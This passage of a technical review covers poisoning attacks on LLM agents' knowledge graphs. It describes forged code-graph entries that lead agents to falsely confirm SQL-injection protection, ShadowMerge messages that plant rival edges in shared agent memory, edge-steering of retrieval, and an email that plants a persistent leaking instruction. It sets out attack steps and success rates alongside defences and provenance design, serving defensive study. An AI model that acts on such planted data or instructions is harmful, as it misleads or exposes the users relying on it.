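An outsider would need one more step. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could trick a signed-in employee into running a prepared query, or break into the ingestion pipeline, the software that builds the graph. In some cloud systems, malware on an employee's computer could also steal their saved login.

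Other owners could easily end up with a similar setup. Neo4j's *Tools*, the documentation for its MCP server, says that agents can see a tool for write queries unless the owner hides it. The page warns that queries written by a language model can cause harm and that the tool is only for development environments, but read-only mode is off by default.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five preconditions for the attack:

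1. Agents query a structured store of data.
2. An attacker can get write access, typically because the tools share a login.
3. Individual entries carry no record of where they came from.
4. Agents treat the results of a query as fact.
5. Nothing compares the store with the authoritative source, which in this case is the code itself.

The team checked the system again after the experiments and found all five still in place. An owner can check most of them by looking at how the system is set up. The fourth concerns how language models behave, and the study's results show that it depends on the model, the question and the quality of the forgery.

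### An invented sanitiser

SQL injection is an old way to attack websites and apps. The attacker types a database command into a form, and a badly written program pastes the text into its own query, so the database runs the command. A sanitiser is a function that cleans the user's text before the program puts it in a query.

The team first asked an agent whether a certain path through the code had this protection. The agent searched the graph for the function that receives user requests, found nothing, and replied that it could not confirm any protection. The team then added three functions to the graph, linked by edges into a chain of calls: one to receive requests, a sanitiser, and one to run database queries. The sanitiser did not exist in the real code. This time the agent followed the chain, found the sanitiser and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

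In a follow-up, the agent could also search work items, the tickets in which developers record their tasks. No ticket supported the sanitiser's existence, but the agent kept its conclusion, reasoning that developers don't record every code change in a ticket. That is often true of real projects, so a missing ticket is weak evidence of forgery.

This scenario may be easier for the attacker than a real case. The graph contained nothing about this path before the attack, so the false entries contradicted nothing. To hide a weakness in real code, an attacker would have to attach the sanitiser to a real function, whose existing edges might still show an unprotected route to the database. The experiment doesn't show what an agent would conclude if it found both routes.

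### A changed property on a genuine function

In another scenario, the attacker edits an existing node instead of adding one. The node represents a genuine function that builds its database queries unsafely. Its properties record that the queries are not parameterised (a parameterised query keeps the user's text separate from the command), that nothing sanitises the input, and that nobody has reviewed the code. The attacker changes these values to make it appear that the queries are parameterised, that the input is sanitised as advised by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and that the security team has approved the function. A search for suspicious new nodes would not find this node, because it is genuine.

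The team modified no production data, so it gave three models the false properties in a prompt and asked whether the SQL injection problem had been dealt with. GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim in all 89 valid trials. When the prompt also showed the unsafe values from ten weeks earlier, they accepted it in 88 of 89. Models also accepted it in every trial of a smaller test with a tool, which ran ten trials per model.

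These figures are weak evidence that the models were careless. A developer who had really repaired the function could have left exactly the same record, and only the code would differ, so a model that rejected the record would have to reject real repairs too. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that software check for a matching code change whenever a security property changes, but they have not tested this.

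### Four further scenarios

The remaining scenarios apply the same method to other questions that developers ask.

| False entries | Nodes added | Intended conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A very high version number for a real package, and a fake successor to it | 3 | The developer should install the attacker's package |
| A harmless-looking logging package that depends on a malicious one | 3 | The malicious package is a normal part of the project |
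| A monitoring account whose address belongs to the attacker | 4 | The company is collecting its security records properly |
| Examples of unsafe code, presented as the usual way to do things | 6 | New code should follow the same pattern |

Including the three nodes for the sanitiser, the team added 19 nodes, or 0.000045 per cent of the graph. That share indicates how hard the entries would be to find by browsing. It has little to do with how well the attack works, because a query for one function returns the same entries whether the graph has a thousand nodes or 42 million.

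### 269 acceptances in 269 trials

For the main experiment, the team gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying a code graph. They ran each model on the sanitiser scenario 30 times, each in a new session. The system prompt gave the model the role of a security analyst and required a yes or no answer with a brief reason. The user then asked whether the code prevented SQL injection and told the model to check the graph.

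The tool was a stand-in that ignored the query and always returned the three invented functions. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. The team then repeated the experiment with a real Neo4j database containing the false entries and got almost identical results.

Two people classified each reply as trusting, sceptical or mixed, and agreed on 94 per cent of them. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 replies were originally classified as "mixed". The team moved them to "trusting" because the model had answered yes and added only general caveats. Without that change, its rate of trusting replies would be 80 per cent, and the other eight models would stay at 100. Even for a model with 30 acceptances out of 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to $0.025^{1/30}$, or about 88 per cent.

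The fake package version produced the same outcome, with the models accepting it in all 270 trials. In ten trials with each of three models, acceptance of the unsafe code examples was between 0 and 20 per cent, because the models recognised practices such as writing a password into the program as bad whatever the graph contained. They could do this from general knowledge of programming, which can't show whether a particular company has a particular function.

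When the team asked three of the models to analyse the function's security instead of asking for a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 55.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute the drop to hedging. A hedged answer is less harmful than a false assurance, but it doesn't show that the model suspected the data.

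The team considers the yes-or-no question more typical for an agent. That may be right for automated checks, where software needs a definite result to continue. A security specialist who asks for a review would probably get something closer to the open-ended result.

### How convincing the forgery had to be

The team also varied the quality of the false record. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model accepted the record when a tool returned it.

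| Level | False record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, naive | A suspicious name containing the word "hack" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, basic | A sensible name with a detail that doesn't fit, such as the wrong file extension | 31.6 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 2, competent | A name in the usual style and a reference to OWASP | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3, expert | The same, with records of a code review, security tests and an audit | 100 | 100 | 100 |

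The models looked at the content of the record, since none accepted the crudest version. But level 2 is easy to reach, because anyone who can query the graph can see how its functions are named and copy the style. The jump from level 1 to level 2 is also somewhat smaller than it looks for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper describes these figures as a strict count of trusting replies, and on that count the model's level 2 result is 80 per cent.

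### Pasted text and tool results

GPT-5.1 accepted the false chain of functions in none of 30 trials when the team pasted it into the prompt as text, but in all 30 when it came from a tool. A message formatted as a tool result had the same effect as a real tool call. GPT-4o accepted the chain every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly every time, whether it came as prompt text or from a tool.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that models treat a tool result as an observation and pasted text as a claim to assess. This could explain GPT-5.1's behaviour, because a model working as an agent has to rely on its tools for most of what it does. Other results in the paper make this explanation less certain.

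In some versions of the test, the invented functions' names had a prefix marking them as part of a security test, so that the team could find and delete them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each accepted the pasted text in all 20 trials with the prefix and in none of the 20 without it. The paper calls the prefix a minor cue for scepticism, but acceptance was higher with it. GPT-5.1's resistance to pasted text therefore depended on the names as well as the method of delivery. The 269 acceptances are unaffected, because that experiment used names without the prefix.

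The two prompts differed in other ways. The tool returned structured records with security notes, and the user had told the model to check the graph. The pasted version was a single line that named the functions and their files and described the sanitiser in two words. GPT-5.1 may have sensibly decided that one line was not enough to rule out SQL injection, without doubting the data itself.

In a further experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, a tool result was at best as persuasive as text pasted into a user's message. The team tried 16 combinations of message type, format and instructions, with ten trials of each. The model accepted the claim in every trial that placed it in a user's message. Acceptance ranged from 40 to 100 per cent when the claim was in a plain-text tool result, and was 100 per cent when the tool result was in JSON, a common format for structured data. The paper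 attributes 62.9 per cent of the variation to the combination of message type and format, but recalculating that share from the 16 published results gives 15.7 per cent.

Later studies also found no general rule. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave six models false information from either a tool or a user. The models repeated false search results in 75.4 per cent of cases when a tool returned them and 77.4 per cent when a user supplied them. For false results from a calculator program, the rates were 40.2 per cent from the tool and 1.8 per cent from a user.

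Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a made-up item. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code appeared in a tool result and in 60 of 60 when it appeared in ordinary text. Bronder notes that the model had no evidence against the code, so repeating it could be a competent way to do the task. The same is true of the invented sanitiser. The GPT-5.1 result suggests that owners should test an agent with the tools and prompts it will really use, since a test with pasted text can give a very different result.

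### Newer models

No direct replication of the nine-model experiment appears to have been published, and those models are no longer the latest. The closest later test is by Yang and colleagues, who altered web search results and measured how often a model repeated the false value in its answer. The average for 14 models was 68.0 per cent when the value was plausible, such as the name of a former office-holder, and 12.6 per cent when it was unrelated to the question. Plausible falsehoods also worked much better than crude ones with the sanitiser.

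Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the same questions. Each model repeated the plausible false value about half the time, and still did so 33 to 40 per cent of the time on questions it had answered correctly without a tool.

These rates are below 100 per cent, but they don't show that newer models would resist a poisoned code graph. The search questions were about public facts, which a model may remember from training. The 14 models repeated false values more often when the facts changed quickly. False values about a private codebase are even harder to resist, because a model has probably never seen the code.

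Newer models may do better when general knowledge is enough to expose the falsehood. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tested AI security agents with false write-ups of hacking exercises, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had accepted, but both had difficulty with others. Whether an agent rejected a false claim also depended on whether it had access to evidence that could disprove it.

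### Warnings and second opinions

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues instructed the models to verify every tool result independently, or to treat all outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. An agent whose only tool is the poisoned graph has no other source to check the data against.

Other experiments found that sceptical prompts helped slightly. Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls reduced the repetition of false search results from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent, and of false calculations from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) likewise found only modest gains. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) notes that asking the same tool again can return clean evidence if only one reply was false, but a poisoned graph returns the false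 entry every time.

Another approach is to ask the model to reconsider after it has answered. The team tried two follow-up questions. In one, they named the invented function and asked whether an attacker could have planted it. In the other, they asked more generally whether any of the evidence might be unreliable. The table shows how often the model then questioned the data, in per cent.

| Follow-up question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
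|---|---|---|---|
| Names the function, false data pasted as text | 100 | 43.3 | 26.7 |
| Names the function, false data from a tool | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| General, false data | 100 | 96.7 | 73.3 |
| General, genuine data | 100 | 96.7 | 73.3 |

The general question made the models doubt genuine data exactly as often as false data, so it can't identify an attack. Naming the function looks more effective, but a defender would already have to suspect that function to ask about it. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this version, and a model might doubt any function after such a pointed question.

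A second source of evidence worked better. The team gave three models another tool, which searched the source code and reported that the sanitiser wasn't there. With only the graph, all three models accepted the claim every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never clearly accepted it in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials. Most replies pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim.

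However, four of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten replies were "mixed". In the main experiment, the team counted mixed replies as acceptances if they accepted the false claim. If these four did so, the model's acceptance rate would be 40 per cent instead of zero. The test was also simple, because the second tool gave a clear and correct answer. Bronder found something similar when Claude Opus 5 had a reliable tool for checking the colour code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code. Real sources are less clear-cut. For example, a graph may lag a few days behind the code, so the two conflict over a function that a developer has just added.

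*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tests how small language models handle such disagreements. The models had to classify network traffic from the reports of four detection programs. When one program gave false reports, accuracy fell to 50 to 72 per cent for models given no extra guidance. When three did, no model exceeded 13 per cent. Even when all four programs reported their real findings but disagreed, one model abstained in 63 per cent of cases.

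Zhang then added a check that the four programs could not influence, which compared the raw traffic with known examples. With three programs giving false reports, accuracy rose to between 84 and 88 per cent. Errors in the check carried over into the system. The equivalent check for a code graph is to read the code. Comparing the graph with a second database would add little if the same pipeline had filled both.

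### What read-only access leaves open

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access as the main defence. If the agents' login can't write to the database, nobody can use it to add a sanitiser or change a property. This works with any model, causes no false alarms and may need only one change to the connection settings.

Write access should be restricted in the database itself. Neo4j Labs publishes an MCP server whose read-only mode checked queries before passing them on. According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026), some add-on procedures could bypass that check in versions before 0.6.0 and modify data. The update strengthened the check, but the advisory warns that only limiting the database login's permissions can guarantee what the server does.

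That advice is harder to follow with Neo4j's free Community Edition. According to Neo4j's *Authentication and authorization*, roles with different permissions are a feature of the Enterprise Edition, and the Community Edition has only limited user management. An older manual page, *User and role management*, states that every Community Edition user has administrator privileges. A graph owner using that edition therefore depends more heavily on the MCP server's own read-only mode.

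Read-only access also does not help with false entries already in the graph. Keeping older copies can help find them. When the team showed models an earlier copy without the sanitiser, the models recognised the sanitiser as a recent addition and treated it as suspicious. The same method failed for the changed property in the earlier test with old and new values.

The largest gap is the ingestion pipeline, which needs write access. An attacker who controls it can insert the same three functions, and they will arrive in the same way as genuine ones. The paper suggests logging all changes and looking for nodes created by hand instead of by the pipeline. That would have exposed the team's own additions, but not false entries from the pipeline. Comparing the graph with the source code would still reveal those.

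Even that comparison can fail if the attacker gets a file into the codebase. The file could contain a function that has a sanitiser's name but does nothing. The graph would record the function correctly and a search of the code would find it, so someone would have to read it to discover the problem. Companies usually review new code before accepting it, which makes this route harder than writing to the database.

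### Four other platforms

The team did not attack any other system, but it compared the five preconditions with public documentation for four products that combine code analysis with an AI assistant.

| Product | Possible route | Assessed feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcegraph with Cody | Upload a false index of the code through the build system | High |
| Semgrep with Assistant | Store a false note that a certain security warning is usually wrong | Moderate to high |
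| CodeQL with Copilot Autofix | Contribute rules that raise false alerts and lead to harmful "fixes" | Moderate |
| JetBrains Qodana with AI Assistant | Change the settings in a code repository | Low to moderate |

Only Sourcegraph fully met all five preconditions. The assessment shows where a tester might start, but public documentation can't show how an assistant would respond to false data or whether a particular customer has left the attack route open. The harmful "fixes" are especially uncertain because the models in the main study usually rejected plainly unsafe code.

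The attack suggested for Sourcegraph goes through the system that builds the index, so giving the assistant a read-only login would not prevent it. The same problem affects graphs that store an agent's memories. Neo4j's *Structure Is Not Security* (2026), a conference talk about such graphs, argues that the database is the wrong place to look for the attack, because false statements arrive as text and the extraction step turns them into nodes that the agent later trusts.

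## Agent memory graphs poisoned through ordinary messages: ShadowMerge

Some AI agents remember past conversations so that users don't have to repeat their preferences or procedures. After each exchange, memory software selects what to keep. Simple systems store separate pieces of text and search them as plain RAG does. Others, such as Graphiti and the graph version of Mem0, build a knowledge graph from the conversation, much as GraphRAG does from documents. Tampering with the code graph required a login with write permission, but here the memory software has that permission, and anyone who talks to the agent can cause the software to write an edge.

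*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies what happens when several people share an agent's memory graph. Suppose a purchasing department has an agent that remembers what any employee tells it about suppliers. One employee could send it a message that changes the answer a colleague gets next week. The attacker in the study has an ordinary account and cannot see the graph, call the retrieval software or alter the colleague's question. The attacker must know that the memory is shared and guess what the colleague will ask.

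### How a message becomes a rival edge

Suppose the memory already holds the true relation (Corvane Cells, owned by, Orrin Holdings), and the attacker wants the agent to name Brask Capital instead. The attacker's message has to get through three stages:

1. **Extraction.** Like a forged document, the message has to yield a complete relation between named things.
2. **Merging.** The software matches names to existing nodes, so "Corvane" may join Corvane Cells. It also reduces different wordings of a relation to one, so "belongs to" may become "owned by". If both matches work, Corvane has two owners. If the extracted relation is "works with", the new edge doesn't compete with the true one.
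3. **Retrieval.** When the colleague asks who owns Corvane, the false edge has to be among those that the software retrieves from around the Corvane node.

Luo and colleagues call the result a relation-channel conflict. The true relation $\pi^+$ and the false one $\pi^-$ share an entity $a$ but have different values:

$$\pi^+ = (a, r^+, v^+), \qquad \pi^- = (a, r^-, v^-), \qquad r^- \in \mathcal{C}_a(r^+), \qquad v^- \neq v^+.$$

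$\mathcal{C}_a(r^+)$ is the set of relation names that the memory treats as equivalent to $r^+$ or retrieves along with it. The memory accepts the false edge alongside the true one, and the agent's language model has to choose between them.

ShadowMerge first picks an entity that the colleague's question is likely to reach, then a conflicting relation, and then wording that should survive extraction. The attacker can't test these choices on the real graph and relies on estimates from public software. Preparing one message cost about half a US cent at GPT-4o's prices. In a smaller test, replacing any one of the three steps with a cruder version cut the attack success rate from 91.3 per cent to between 54 and 57 per cent.

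### Results on Mem0 and Graphiti

The main experiments used three assistants with Mem0's graph memory. One answered medical questions from PubMedQA, one recommended products from WebShop, and one carried out risky office tasks from ToolEmu, such as payments and file sharing. GPT-5.5 extracted the relations and ran the agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged most of the results.

Each of the 113 trials began with 20 exchanges on other subjects and one genuine exchange about the target, followed by the attack. The team then asked five questions that the attacker wanted to influence and ten unrelated ones. For comparison, it tried a plain false statement and adapted two earlier attacks, GRAGPoison and MINJA. MINJA targets memories stored as text. The table shows the percentage of targeted questions on which the agent gave the attacker's chosen result.

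| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0 | 44.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |

Accuracy on unrelated questions was 97.3 per cent after ShadowMerge, compared with 98.4 per cent without an attack, so users would have little reason to suspect that the memory had been poisoned.

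Most of ShadowMerge's advantage came before the agent started to answer. Its false relation was attached to the intended entity in 95.8 per cent of cases. The software retrieved the relation in 94.8 per cent of cases, compared with 57.9 per cent for the adapted GRAGPoison's material. ShadowMerge's relation ranked first in 91.6 per cent of retrievals, compared with 26.2 per cent for GRAGPoison. Agents almost always followed ShadowMerge's false relation once it was retrieved.

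The 50-point gap is weak evidence of how GRAGPoison performs in its original setting, where it plants whole documents. Luo and colleagues had to adapt it to at most four chat messages, and they did not try to fit those messages to the memory's merging rules. On the medical questions, the adapted attack did worse than simply stating the falsehood, which suggests that the adaptation weakened it.

The set-up also favoured the attacker because each memory held only one genuine exchange about the target, and the false message came after it. Raising the number of unrelated exchanges from 20 to 40 left the ASR at 90 per cent, but the team didn't vary the number of genuine exchanges about the target. In a department where a dozen people had mentioned that Orrin owns Corvane, the false edge might have had more competition. The agents' instructions also told them to use relevant evidence from the memory.

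Graphiti was somewhat harder to attack. On ten of the ToolEmu targets, the attack success rate was 80 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for Mem0. Every message produced the intended relation, but a fifth of those relations were not attached to the intended entity.

### Paraphrasing, and what to do with a contradiction

Luo and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model paraphrased the attacker's message before the memory software processed it. The average attack success rate was 91.3 per cent both with and without paraphrasing. A faithful paraphrase keeps the company, the relation and the false owner, which are all the attack needs.

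They suggest that the memory should instead record who wrote each edge, limit who can change which relations, and deal with contradictions before showing them to other users. They didn't test any of these ideas, and contradictions are hard to handle. *StateFuse* (2026) presents a memory that keeps and shows conflicting claims instead of overwriting one. On a standard set of conflicting facts, it was no more accurate than simpler designs because the right answer was often the latest one. Preferring the latest claim would help an attacker whose message arrives last.

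Graphiti is designed to resolve contradictions by marking an older fact as expired when a newer statement conflicts with it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) exploited this mechanism in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. A single contradicting message made Graphiti expire the true fact in 155 of 187 tests, and a search limited to facts still marked valid then usually missed it.

### Genuine records, chosen by somebody else's edges

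In the main attack in that paper, another user adds edges that affect which records the agent reads. The agent still reads only genuine records, and the attack contains no false statement for a defender to find. In one test, an agent had to pay whichever of two authors was born first, Karen Joy Fowler or Bruce Chatwin. A compromised agent that shared the memory added six edges, which moved the correct record from first place to second, and the payment went to Fowler instead of Chatwin.

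The memory in this test was HippoRAG 2, which ranks records by personalised PageRank. The method simulates a walk that starts at the entities in the question, follows edges at random and keeps jumping back to the start. The agent receives the records that the walk visits most. A new edge from a starting entity diverts some of those visits, and a later version of the paper estimates how many:

$$\kappa = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(s)\,\frac{W}{W+S}.$$

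Here $\pi(s)$ is the share of visits that go to the starting entity $s$, $\alpha$ is the chance of jumping back at each step, $S$ is the total weight of the entity's existing edges, and $W$ is the weight the attacker adds.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\pi(s)$ is 0.2 and $S$ is 6, and an irrelevant record's score is 0.03 too low for the shortlist. One added edge of weight 1 raises the score by about 0.014, two raise it by 0.025 and three by 0.033, so the shortlist changes only with the third. Checking each edge as it arrives would reveal no change to the shortlist from the first two and nothing untrue in any of the three. In an experiment on MuSiQue questions, the rate of wrong answers rose to 72 per cent after 16 such writes against one target.

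Other ways of choosing records have similar thresholds. Mem0's graph search considers at most 100 relations around the entities in a question. When the attacker added one relation to an entity, the true relation dropped out of consideration on 1.3 per cent of questions, rising to 21.8 per cent with 50 added and half with 100. Graphiti has an optional setting that ranks facts by how often people mention them. With that setting on, the attacker made 70 per cent of the agent's 66 correct answers wrong by resubmitting a few of the victim's own facts, all in messages that a fact-checker would have approved.

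*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases on agent memories that store text, facts or notes rather than graphs. Some attacks spread a falsehood over several messages, for instance by mentioning a new server, then its speed, and later an address that belongs to the attacker. Consistency checks made when records were written to memory stopped many single harmful records but were much less reliable against these combinations, because each part looked plausible on its own and the harm emerged only when the agent retrieved them together.

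### The accumulability criterion

The first version of the *Selection Integrity* paper, from June 2026, proposed a test for which memories this kind of attack can affect. Despite its name, the accumulability criterion is about how a system selects records and sets no limit on the number of writes. A memory is exposed if it meets both of these conditions:

- Edges with no source text behind them can change which records make the shortlist, and not merely their order.
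- The change can be large enough to overcome a genuine record's lead.

The researchers compared several selection methods:

| Selection method | Effect of the attacker's edges |
|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2, personalised PageRank | Wrong answers on four sets of questions |
| Graphiti, summaries of Leiden communities | Target moved to the wrong community in 35 of 38 cases, with 27 wrong answers |
| Graphiti, distance between nodes | Order changed in 3 of 8 cases, but no correct record lost in 28 |
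| Graphiti, default text search | No change in 8 cases |
| Mem0, search by meaning | No change |

Relying heavily on the graph doesn't in itself make a memory vulnerable. Replacing the distance method with ordinary text search changed the shortlist far more than replacing PageRank did, yet the distance method lost no correct records. The distance method chooses candidates by text and uses the graph only to reorder them, so an added edge can't bring in a record that wasn't already a candidate. Fei and colleagues proved that such a method is safe as long as the correct record's lead in the text search is bigger than any boost the graph can give.

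They showed that some records are safer than others under PageRank. A record where the walk starts keeps a share of the visits that no added edge can take away. In their example that share is 0.10, and the attacker can give a wrong record at most 0.05. Records that the walk reaches only through other entities have little or no such protection, so multi-hop questions are the most vulnerable. The attack spoiled 19.8 per cent of previously correct answers on MuSiQue and 4.8 per cent on HotpotQA, where more of the correct records are starting points.

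The harm extended to actions, with 28 of 499 transfers in a simulated payment system going to the wrong recipient. Defences that checked the retrieved records did no better than no defence, since every record was authentic. The team's own defence, AuthSelect, repeats the selection without edges from untrusted sources and uses the second answer if the two differ. It prevented all 28 wrong transfers and increased response time by 2 to 3 per cent. It also discards honest contributions from untrusted sources, and in a small test with nine harmless cases, removing them all eliminated their benefit to the agent.

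These experiments assumed an attacker who could write edges directly, such as a compromised agent. In June, the researchers reported that text alone caused no hidden harm in 35 tests. In the later version, however, text that HippoRAG 2 processed in the usual way changed the shortlist on about a third of 200 questions, without any of the attacker's own passages appearing on it. Ordinary contributors can therefore steer the selection too, though a changed shortlist doesn't always produce a wrong answer.

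The later version also replaces AuthSelect with a narrower rule, which counts a user's edges only where they touch that user's own records. The new rule reduced hidden changes from 33 to 2 per cent in the simplest version of the text test. In the test with resubmitted facts, it preserved 65 of the 66 correct answers.

### Shared and private memory

Both attacks work only if the attacker and the victim use the same graph. A team assistant with a shared memory is exposed, as is a group of agents that save their findings in one store. If each user has a separate memory, a false edge from the attacker's messages affects only the attacker's own graph.

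Records from different owners have to stay separate at every step, including merging. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that labelled each record with its owner but ignored the label when it looked for near-duplicates, so one customer's record could suppress another's. The developers fixed this by making the software skip any pair with different owners.

Separate memories also lose information that people want to share. In a set of long two-person conversations, more than half of one speaker's questions depended on something the other had said. Blocking the other speaker's contributions stopped the steering attack but lowered recall by 17.9 percentage points.

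A private memory can also be poisoned through what its owner's agent reads. In the *MemoryDojo* tests (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker had no account and planted instructions once, in material that a tool returned to the agent. All five memory systems tested, including Graphiti and Mem0, were vulnerable to some degree. For example, an email might falsely state that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the instruction as a preference could keep leaking them long after the user has deleted the email.

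## Tracing an answer back to its source text: GraphRAGProv

An owner who discovers a forged page or a malicious email has to find everything the software stored because of it. This requires provenance, a record of where each stored statement came from and how the system used it to compute an answer. The lack of such a record was one of the five preconditions for the attack on the code graph.

Users need provenance too. If a system answers that Brask Capital owns Corvane Cells, someone who doubts it should be able to trace the answer to the edge, and the edge to the sentence it came from.

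### What to record at ingestion

The software has to make most of the record during ingestion, because some of the information is hard to recover later. The web page may change, and an ordinary triple gives no sign of which words the extracting model relied on. An invented record for the ownership of Corvane might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | S-4071: (Orrin Holdings, owns, Corvane Cells) |
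| Document | D-218, the second website's page on Corvane Cells |
| Version | Third copy, with the fingerprint 9f3c71 |
| Fetched | 2 March 2026, 09:12 |
| Chunk | 1 of 1 |
| Text spans | "Orrin Holdings", characters 51–64; "has belonged to", 15–29; "Corvane Cells", 1–13 |
| Extraction | Model extractor-2.1, prompt version 7, 2 March 2026, 09:40 |
| Later changes | 2 March: software merged this chunk's "Corvane Cells" with the node from D-107. 9 March: an employee changed the relation from "controls" to "owns" |

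The version matters because an editor may revert a bad edit after the crawler has copied it. The owner therefore has to keep the copy as well as its fingerprint. The character positions are valid only for that copy.

Recording the model and prompt version helps find mistakes that affect many statements. If one version of the prompt led the model to record advisers as owners, the graph's owner can look up every statement produced with that version. Merges also need an entry because they can attach a correct statement to the wrong company. If "Corvane" on another page meant a different firm, the graph's owner needs to know which statements belonged to each node before the merge in order to undo it.

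An edge added directly to the graph has no source sentence, so a missing record is suspicious. An attacker who can write edges can probably write a false record too, but software can compare the record's quotations with the stored copy of the source. To pass this check, the attacker would have to cite genuine text that doesn't support the statement or plant a forged document. Deletion is harder to handle, because the record may disappear along with the edge unless the owner keeps a log the attacker can't change.

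### Four ways to store the record

Many graphs of triples use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A plain RDF triple has no field for its source or a date. Named graphs and RDF-star are two ways to add this information, while property graphs usually rely on links to chunks. PROV, a W3C vocabulary from 2013, provides standard terms for describing where something came from.

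| Method | How it records the source of (Orrin Holdings, owns, Corvane Cells) | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Links to chunks in a property graph | Edges join the Orrin and Corvane nodes to the chunk that mentions them | An edge can't start or end at another edge, so "owns" has no link of its own |
| Named graphs | The triple goes into a labelled group, such as all triples from one page, and other triples describe the group | Details about one triple require a group for that triple alone |
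| RDF-star | Another triple refers to the ownership triple and gives its source | The same triple from two pages counts as one triple, so each occurrence needs its own identifier |
| PROV | Standard terms connect the statement to the extraction, the chunk and the document | The owner still needs one of the other methods to attach these terms to a statement |

Developers can work around the limitation of property graphs by storing a chunk's identifier as a property of the edge, or by turning the statement into a node, which can have its own links. AWS Labs' *Overview* of its graph-building toolkit describes a design that puts statements on a separate level between the text chunks and the entities.

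Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey mainly about the training data of language models, note that complex systems often use a separate provenance graph to document how they process data. PROV suits this purpose. It distinguishes things, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or software responsible. Part of the record for Corvane would read:

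```
S-4071          wasGeneratedBy      extraction-88
extraction-88   used                chunk-1 of D-218
extraction-88   wasAssociatedWith   extractor-2.1
chunk-1         wasDerivedFrom      D-218, version 3
```

The common terms let different programs read each other's records, but a developer could use PROV correctly and still leave the text span out of a record.

### What Microsoft GraphRAG and Neo4j keep by default

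The usual tools keep enough information to find the chunks behind an entity, but much less about individual statements. The table compares the standard fields in Microsoft GraphRAG with those in Neo4j's Python package for building graphs.

| Information | Microsoft GraphRAG | Neo4j's package |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Text, title and an identifier calculated from the text | File path, if the owner supplies document information |
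| Time | Creation date of the input file | Time at which the software creates the document node |
| Chunk behind an entity | Yes | Yes |
| Chunk behind a relation | Yes | No |
| Exact text behind a relation | No | No |
| Extracting model and prompt version | No | No |
| History of merges | No | No |

Microsoft GraphRAG calculates a document's identifier from its text, according to Microsoft's *Inputs*. A page that changes by one word therefore gets a new identifier, and no standard field links it to the previous version. Identical text from two websites gets the same identifier. Owners can add the web address and other details as metadata if they load the documents from structured files, but the software leaves metadata out of the chunks by default. If an article names its author only at the top, later chunks won't contain the name.

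Each relation in Microsoft GraphRAG has a list of the chunks that mention it, according to Microsoft's *Outputs*, but the software merges all relations that have the same source and target entities and combines their descriptions. If one page reports that Orrin owns Corvane and another that Orrin advises it, both claims go into a single entry with one description and two chunks. Someone would have to reread the chunks to find out which one each claim came from. An optional feature for extracting claims stores a short piece of source text with each claim, but it is off by default, and Microsoft describes it as mainly useful for finding things like fraud.

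Neo4j's package loses the source of a relation at a later step. Its extraction code links every entity to the chunk it came from but adds no such link for the relations between entities. The source is still easy to work out at this point, because the software creates separate nodes for each chunk. If the Orrin and Corvane nodes both came from chunk 12, so did the edge between them.

That changes when the software merges matching nodes, which it does by default after each run, according to Neo4j's *User Guide*. Orrin and Corvane may then each have links to a dozen chunks, and the graph no longer shows which chunk stated the ownership. Neo4j's merging code also combines relations of the same type that lead to the same node. If two chunks give different values for the same property of a company, the code keeps only one.

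A property graph can hold more detailed records. A tool from the database company FalkorDB stores chunk identifiers and character positions on each relation. It omits the positions when the software has replaced pronouns with names before extraction, because the model then gives positions in the rewritten text, which don't match the original. When several chunks state the same relation, the tool keeps the longest description and lists all the chunks. A forged page with a long description of Orrin's ownership could therefore supply the wording for a relation that also cites genuine pages.

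### Extraction with quotations

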